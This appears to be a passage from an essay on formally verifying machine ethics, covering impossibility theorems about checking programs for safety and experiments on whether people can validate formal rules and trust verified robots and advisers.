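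De Millo and colleagues argued that program verifications are too long and dull for people to discuss with one another, so people can only believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". They concluded that verification was bound to fail because it could not affect anyone's confidence in a program.

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied that year in a *Letter to the Editor*. He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but reached wrong conclusions. In his view, it presented a false choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and naive enthusiasts who expected too much of it.

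Proof checkers such as Lean have since weakened the argument, because people can scrutinize the checker instead of reading every long proof.

People still need the social process De Millo and colleagues described to decide whether a theorem expresses what they meant, and ethical rules have an advantage here. The aircraft's policy has four principles, which a committee can discuss in an afternoon. People can try the rules on new cases, compare them with other codes and complain when they produce a bad answer. The dispute among Juno's developers was a small example of this process. It worked because someone noticed that the house should have been evacuated, which no proof checker could have done.

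In a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), a reader who had worked with statistical and economic software for ten years could not recall a single case in which a proof of correctness would have been useful. The reader divided software errors into mistakes in the program and mistakes in the specification. This is one person's experience, in a field where few errors put anyone in immediate danger, but the distinction explains why a proof can eliminate every mistake in the program and leave mistakes in the specification untouched.

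### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some critics go further and argue that it is mathematically impossible to verify that a machine is ethical or safe. The theorems they cite are correct, but most apply to methods that must work for every possible program.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, establishes that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does. For example, no checker can always determine whether a program ever orders a robot to hit someone. If that order were added to the end of a harmless program, the new program would give it only if the original finished. The checker would therefore reveal whether any program finishes or runs for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always do this, a result known as the undecidability of the halting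 problem.

Rice's theorem rules out a universal checker, but not proofs about particular programs or a checker that sometimes returns no answer. AJPF's proofs about the aircraft concern one program with a finite number of cases, so the theorem does not affect them.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that developers should build systems from parts they have already proved safe, instead of trying to check an arbitrary system afterwards. They also propose a filter in which a "judge function" examines each output, and the system replaces any output the function rejects with one known to be acceptable. This works for any program that always finishes. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge function. If it applied the smart home's double-effect conditions, the filter would reliably block the evacuation.

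They also claim that if a system always finishes, its other properties become decidable. This is true for inputs of a fixed length, because a computer could in principle try them all, but an earlier result shows that it is false for inputs of unlimited length.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) applies logical limits to ethics through a version of the trolley problem. An engineer with a criminal past has written software for a railway switch, and it might contain a hidden instruction that sends a trolley towards workers on the track. A robot must decide whether to release the engineer or keep the engineer in custody. It has the complete source code, and nothing in the scenario is random or secret. The robot should clearly release the engineer if the software is safe, and otherwise should not.

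Englert and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always make this choice correctly, even if the software is guaranteed to finish quickly on every input. In their proof, the switch software receives an input of *n* digits and simulates the first *n* steps of another program. If that program finishes within those steps, the software carries out the hidden instruction. Some input therefore triggers the instruction if and only if the other program eventually finishes, so a robot that could always tell whether such an input exists could also solve the halting problem.

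The robot could test the software on longer and longer inputs. If the software is malicious, the robot will eventually find an input that proves it, but if the software is harmless, the search may never end and the engineer may never be released from custody.

The theorem rules out a robot that "will always act ethically", as the 2014 publicity put it, if "always" includes judging any program that anyone gives it. It does not show that such cases are common. Englert and colleagues accept that they might be rare and artificial, and explain that even a "typical" program is surprisingly hard to define. The theorem also does not apply to an aircraft choosing among four landing sites.

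Englert and colleagues recommend making formal verification compulsory. A manufacturer would have to supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. The same requirement would help in the railway case, because the robot would only have to check the engineer's proof. But the robot would still detain an honest engineer who could not find a proof. Englert and colleagues also worry that governments might misuse their theorem to excuse a war crime as a provably unavoidable error.

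*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) adds two other classical results. One is Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Under this theorem, every consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can list, leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Any such system will therefore fail to prove some safe programs safe, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a particular care robot is among them.

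Trakhtenbrot's theorem, from 1950, shows that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. This rules out a general method for certifying safety across all finite computers of any size. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the question is still decidable for one fixed finite system, though the search may take too long to be practical.

Gumbau Mezquita then proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a safe system that rewrites itself will still be safe after its next change. This matters for machines that keep learning. Fetzer made a similar point in 1989 about cruise missiles that reprogrammed themselves in flight. The theorem does not rule out checking each new version, or building a system that installs a new version only if it comes with a proof of safety. Such a system would have to reject some harmless improvements because nobody could prove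 them safe.

The newest result uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of digits. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves will do. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, represents each decision by an AI system as a string *x* that contains the input, the output and the policy. Hasan proves that for any fixed and sound verifier, once *n* is large enough, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

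"*x* complies with the policy, and the complexity of *x* is greater than *n*".

If the verifier could prove such a statement, a short program could search through its proofs until it found one and then print *x*. Apart from a fixed part, this program would only need to contain *n*, which takes about 20 binary digits when *n* is a million. So *x* would have a short description, which contradicts the statement.

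The obstacle is the second half of the statement. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove that any string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. Hasan nevertheless concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant decision above some level of complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier can prove that a decision complies without proving anything about its complexity.

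Suppose a policy forbids a car from exceeding 30 miles an hour, and the record of one decision contains a million random digits of camera noise and a speed of 20. The record is extremely complex, but the verifier only needs to read the speed. If a program can always check a policy in a finite time, a verifier capable of basic arithmetic can certify every decision that complies with it, however complex. Hasan's conclusion is therefore false for these policies. Hasan's practical advice is to attach a proof to each decision, which the theorem allows.

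## Experiments on whether people can check the rules and trust the proof

Dennis and Fisher thought that many people would have approved the smart home's rules without noticing that the rules would leave residents in a burning house, but did not test this. Other researchers have tested whether people can find faults in short formal rules, and whether a proof makes people more willing to rely on a machine. Most of these experiments involve games, military missions or money, so they are indirect evidence about ethical rules.

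### Reading a rule for what it allows

Suppose a blue player in a grid game has to reach a flag within 30 steps without ever standing next to a red player. A programmer gives it the specification

F[0,30] flag ∧ G[0,20] clear,

where F[0,30] means "at some step from 0 to 30", G[0,20] means "at every step from 0 to 20", and "clear" means that no red player is next to blue. Many routes that obey this rule win the game. But the rule stops protecting blue after step 20, so blue could obey it by walking up to a red player at step 25 and reaching the flag at step 28. To validate the specification, a person has to notice that it allows such a route.

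In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested 62 adults, a mix of members of the public and some specialists in formal methods. Each participant judged 30 specifications for a game of capture the flag, choosing one of three answers for each: every plan that obeys the specification wins, some plans that obey it lose, or no plan can obey it.

The participants were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing at random among the three answers. Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

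Participants' most worrying mistake was approving faulty rules, which they did more often than not when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for a winning plan and stopped once they found one. The result supports Dennis and Fisher's view of the smart home.

The 13 participants familiar with formal methods tended to score only a little higher, and they were very confident even when they were wrong, just as much as when they were right. A development team that relied on its most confident member would therefore have little protection against a bad specification.

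Siu and colleagues showed people specifications as formulas, indented English and decision trees. People preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. SLEEC rules also resemble English, so people may like them without being able to check them more accurately. The result might not apply to SLEEC rules, though, because a rule about calling for help after a fall is easier to picture than constraints on grid positions. No published experiment appears to have tested whether people without technical training can predict a robot's behaviour from its SLEEC rules.

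Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can understand formal specifications written in temporal logic, but none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets in the experiment were no longer than a paragraph, "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". The team does not treat the 45% result as an estimate of how well people would do with real robots. Professionals would have more practice and more to lose, but they would face longer rules, and their goals would be vaguer than winning a game.

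### Training people to look for failures

A specification is faulty if even one route that obeys it loses, so asking people to look for such a route should help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in a follow-up, also called *STL*, with 55 adults who each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw routes that obeyed the specification before they answered. They needed three winning routes to answer "valid" and one losing route to answer "invalid".

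| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, with no check on the routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with software that rejected routes that broke the specification | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, but with about 15 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The overall score was 65%, compared with 45% in 2023, but guessing was more likely to succeed this time because there were only two possible answers. If participants either knew the answer or guessed evenly, they knew it in roughly 18% of cases in 2023 and 30% in 2024. This time the researchers found no bias towards approval.

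The drawings suggest why the extra effort achieved so little. In the group whose routes nobody checked, people who wrongly approved a faulty specification had usually drawn routes that did obey it. They concluded from three winning routes that the specification ruled out losing. A thousand successful tests of the toy care robot did not reveal its fault for the same reason. One participant had a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught.

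Hurley and colleagues suggest trying people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. Lawyers already help write SLEEC rules, but nobody seems to have measured whether they find more faults than other people. Another suggestion is for software to show reviewers routes that only just obey the specification, since these are likely to reveal gaps.

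Some evidence suggests that better tools can help. In 2026 Prasad, Austen and colleagues presented pick, a tool for choosing among candidate formulas in temporal logic and two other formal languages. It worked significantly better than showing people the candidates, and helped them notice when none was right.

Showing people more of a machine's reasoning may not help them spot its mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. When the agent had got a task wrong, they judged its work correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps and 65% of the time with a display focused on the outcome. The study was small and did not balance the tasks across the displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, several participants trusted the result because the steps looked logical. People could likewise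 trust a BDI agent's bad choice because its reasons look logical.

### Reading a verification result

People find verification results easier to use with a summary. O'Brien and Arkin, in *An Analysis of Displays for Probabilistic Robotic Mission Verification Results*, tested software that calculates how likely a robot is to complete a mission. Participants at Georgia Tech imagined high-risk missions and decided whether to send the robot or leave the job to a human team. All 41 could see detailed graphs, and three groups also saw a summary as a percentage, a bar or a symbol such as a thumbs-up.

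Three of the five missions had a clear answer because, according to the software, the robot was certain to succeed or certain to fail. On these missions, people without a summary got 5 of 27 decisions wrong (19%), and people with one got 3 of 96 wrong (3%). Only nine people had no summary, so one or two confused participants could account for much of the difference. Confidence was about the same in every group, even though people without a summary made errors more often.

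The other two missions had no correct answer, because the human team would also face risks. When the software gave the robot a 30% chance of success, 23 of the 41 participants sent it anyway. A summary can help people read a number correctly, but they still have to decide how much risk to accept.

The evidence on LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool that finds faults in SLEEC rule sets, is more limited. Kolyakov and colleagues asked a doctor, a psychologist, a philosopher and a software engineer to resolve faults it had found. Users in an earlier study had complained about too much information, so the new version showed only the measures relevant to a conflict, typically 3 instead of 15 or 21. All four worked faster with the new version, taking on average 43% less time to resolve a conflict and 52% less to deal with a missing rule.

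Part of the improvement came from a new feature that completes rules as people type. With only four participants, individual differences also matter. For example, on the care robot's rules, the doctor was faster with the old version than either person who used the new one. More seriously, Kolyakov and colleagues measured speed but did not report whether the repaired rules did what the participants wanted, so people who quickly approved faulty rules would also have scored well.

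### Investing with a proven adviser

The most direct test of whether a proof raises trust comes from finance. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and that an online bank had offered them an adviser that would invest as much of it as they liked. The rest would stay in an account that lost value through inflation and fees.

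The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers. Three were versions of an AI system called FinBot and the fourth was a human called Holger Müller. The first FinBot came with no information about quality checks. The second had a certificate from TÜV, a German organisation best known for inspecting cars. Participants read that it met the necessary standards, but that this did not ensure it functioned correctly.

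The third FinBot was formally verified. According to its description, a computer had checked its results and there were "formal guarantees for its correct functioning". The description also warned that this did not ensure appropriate standards and processes. Müller's description listed training and a certificate from the chamber of commerce, and included a similar warning.

| | FinBot, no information | FinBot, certified | FinBot, verified | Human, certified |
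|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 130 | 133 | 128 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Mistrust (1–5) | 3.97 | 3.93 | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| Dependability (1–7) | 4.43 | 4.45 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Feeling of understanding the adviser (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Mean investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Median investment | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 | €62,500 |

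The proof had no significant effect on trust, mistrust or perceived dependability. The verified FinBot was the least trusted of the four, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The amounts invested did not differ significantly between the three FinBots either. The median was €65,000 for the verified version and €50,000 for the others, but people tended to choose round numbers, so a few different answers could have moved the median a long way. The means for the verified FinBot and the one with no information differed by only about €4,300. Given how widely the answers varied, the true effect of the proof on the mean investment could plausibly be anywhere from a decrease of €3,000 to an increase of €12,000.

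The study's full title includes the question "Irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior?" The results do not support "decisive". Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that the difference was not significant, but suggest that the proof might have affected people's behaviour unconsciously. That explanation is unnecessary until someone shows that the behaviour changed. "Irrelevant" is also too strong, since the experiment could have missed a small effect on trust.

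Participants who trusted their adviser more invested more, and differences in trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in investment, but the proof did not produce that trust. Tausch and colleagues also report that people invested significantly more with the human than with the three FinBots taken together. However, the printed statistics match a comparison with only the FinBot that had no information.

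The proof's only significant effect was that people felt they understood the adviser better, including how it worked and its limits. Tausch and colleagues consider this encouraging, but they did not test whether people actually understood the adviser. The description included almost nothing about how FinBot chose investments, so the proof may only have made people feel better informed.

The wording, "formal guarantees for its correct functioning", was also stronger than a real proof would justify. The researchers' example of a provable property is that FinBot always recommends a low-risk portfolio to a client who wants to avoid risk, but a client who gets that recommendation could still lose money. Even the overstated wording did not raise trust.

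Participants may also have had reason to doubt it. FinBot asked about their investment preferences, but everyone saw the same mix, which included government bonds, shares and cryptocurrencies. A cautious person who had just read that the proven FinBot would deliver the right results may have been surprised to see cryptocurrencies there.

### When the adviser loses money

The researchers then told half the participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year for five years (61% in total), and the other half that it had lost 3% a year (14% in total). Participants read that the market was partly responsible, but the result had a far larger effect than any certificate or proof. They rated the adviser's dependability at an average of 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss.

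Tausch and colleagues expected people who had read about a certificate or proof to feel more let down by a loss, but they found no clear sign of this. Trust fell by somewhat different amounts across the four advisers, though no two differed significantly. Trust in the human, which started highest, may have fallen most. The type of adviser made no significant difference to mistrust or dependability.

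A later experiment did find a backlash. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, Magdalena Wischnewski, who also worked on the FinBot study, and colleagues tested certified AI systems on 644 people in 2026. Certification raised trust and made people less vigilant at first, but the effect faded as they used the system. If a certified system proved unreliable, people were more disappointed than with an uncertified one, and their trust fell further as a result.

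The two results are compatible because the FinBot participants read about one loss that they could blame on the market, whereas an unreliable system gives people evidence that the certificate was wrong. People may treat any accident involving a verified robot as the same kind of evidence, even if the theorem never covered it. For example, if a care robot with a proof about calling for help drops a hot pan on its user, the theorem is still true, but that would reassure few users.

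People also misread simpler labels. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of a seal that certified online shops' business and security practices. Customers took it as a sign that the products were good.

### Labels and the people who issue them

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which putting a seal on an AI system generally did not change people's trust in it. Trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted verification, although they understood seals for it the least. They seem to have liked the idea of a checked system without knowing what the check involved.

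Scharowski and colleagues (2023) report more positive results in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*. They interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland, and found that labels increased people's stated trust and willingness to use AI, especially when more was at stake. Labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more readily than worries about how well a system performs. A proof that a robot obeys its rules is about performance, so a label for it may have less effect.

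Things that people say would reassure them do not always change their decisions. Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers called certification or similar credentials very important in choosing a financial adviser. In their own experiment, a certificate from a well-known inspection body did not significantly change trust or investment. Earlier research they cite on website seals may partly explain this. It found that a label stops helping once a service seems trustworthy enough.

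Interviewees repeatedly bring up who should issue AI labels and certificates. Many interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) liked the idea of a central authority issuing AI labels, though some were sceptical of regulation or of AI itself. In a 2026 interview study of 15 experts and 15 members of the public, also summarised by OwnYourAI, both groups wanted independent certifiers. For high-risk AI, they wanted compulsory certification, real-world tests and frequent rechecking. A single proof from a manufacturer would meet none of these demands, though a proof that outsiders rechecked after every update could help meet them.

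### Following a faulty robot

An imagined investment is weak evidence of how people would treat a real robot. Participants could not lose any money, and FinBot's choices affected only them. A robot may have to act within seconds, and its ethical rules may weigh one person's safety against another's. People might examine a proof more carefully if their own safety depended on it, or they might have no time to think about it.

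A 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech shows how differently people can behave around a physical robot. Volunteers followed an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room, where the researchers used artificial smoke to set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants in the main experiment then followed the robot to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through, although it had just guided half of them badly.

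Discover's *Should Humans Trust Robots?* describes further trials, which brought the total to 42 people. For some, the robot had stopped moving and a researcher had told them it was broken. Some people followed the robot even when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said people seemed to believe that robots "know more about the world than they really do".

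The same group had found almost the opposite in earlier computer simulations, where a single mistake could make users lose much of their trust in a robot. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) report this finding in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* and test whether apologies and promises restore trust. People who judged a robot on a screen were much less forgiving than people in a smoky building. Some volunteers in the building may have assumed that a university would not put them in danger, which would make following the robot reasonable.

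Nobody told these volunteers that the robot was safe, certified or verified, and they relied on it anyway. A proof could hardly make people rely on the robot more here, and the public would need some way to know when to stop following it. Georgia Tech's press release, *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), suggests that researchers may need to ask how to prevent people from trusting robots too much. A monitor could warn people when a proof's assumptions fail, but they might ignore it, since some of these volunteers followed a robot that a researcher had called broken.

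### Certification theatre

Salehi Fathabadi (2026), in *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI*, warns that verification may become "certification theatre", where a system meets formal requirements but does not address people's concerns about understanding, control and accountability. Salehi Fathabadi's earlier paper, *The Trust-Safety Divide*, states that proofs of robot safety "consistently fail to translate into human trust".

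Both are position papers with no experiment of their own. The earlier one cites a survey in which only 44% of people worldwide felt comfortable with businesses using AI. The survey does not compare verified systems with unverified ones, so it cannot show that proofs fail. The FinBot experiment is better evidence for the claim, but one study of an imagined investment is not enough to support "consistently".

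This result also fits poorly with the charge of theatre, because a proof that does not raise trust cannot be giving the public much false reassurance. The stronger evidence for theatre is that people felt they understood the proven FinBot better despite learning so little about it, and that certification made people less vigilant in the 2026 experiment.

Whether a certificate is just for show depends mainly on what the proof covers and what happens if it fails. A family might benefit from a proof that a care robot always calls for help in time, even if none of them can read it, but they would gain nothing from a proof that the robot's menu never freezes, labelled "formally verified". It also matters whether a failed proof can keep the robot off the market, and whether anyone outside the company can check a successful one. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that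 verifiability can undermine accountability. They warn that AI developers may be tempted to overstate how well or responsibly their systems work, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier.

Salehi Fathabadi's remedy is to involve the people affected throughout verification and to turn their values into formal requirements. One example requires an autonomous vehicle to give a "comprehensible" explanation for every routing decision. A model checker could confirm that each explanation is labelled comprehensible, but only a test with people can show whether they understand it. The Lincoln Laboratory experiments are a reason to run that test before putting the word into a specification. Salehi Fathabadi proposes interviews, long-term studies and records of how often people override a system, but has not yet done this work.

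### Proofs for regulators

A common reply is that proofs are meant for regulators and engineers, and that the public only has to trust the regulator, just as airline passengers rely on safety certificates they have never read. Tausch and colleagues similarly suggest that a proof may influence professional buyers who have the time and knowledge to understand it, and they recommend testing this.

Surveys suggest that people want AI to be regulated. In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute report that 72% of people in the UK said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (2026), Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues found that people might support minimum standards for all AI systems, whereas EU law imposes different duties at different levels of risk. Neither finding shows that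 people would trust a particular robot more after a regulator had approved it.

The FinBot experiment came closer to testing that, and the TÜV certificate did not raise trust. This may be only weak evidence about approval by a regulator with legal powers. TÜV had an AI laboratory, but it was not yet certifying AI systems, and participants may have trusted TÜV to inspect brakes without believing that it could inspect an algorithm. The 2024 study of seals suggests that such beliefs about the issuer matter.

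The reply also depends on a regulator's inspectors being able to tell whether a theorem covers the dangers that matter. The formal methods specialists at Lincoln Laboratory did poorly on a similar task, despite being very confident. Inspectors might do much better, since they would have more time, better tools and knowledge of the particular robot, but no published study appears to have tested them.

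An experiment could test both steps. Researchers would show inspectors several care robots, all with valid proofs, but only some of the proofs would address the dangers to users. The inspectors would decide which robots to approve. Members of the public would then see these decisions and choose how far to rely on each robot. If the reply is right, the inspectors would reject the robots with irrelevant proofs, and people would rely more on the robots that deserved it.
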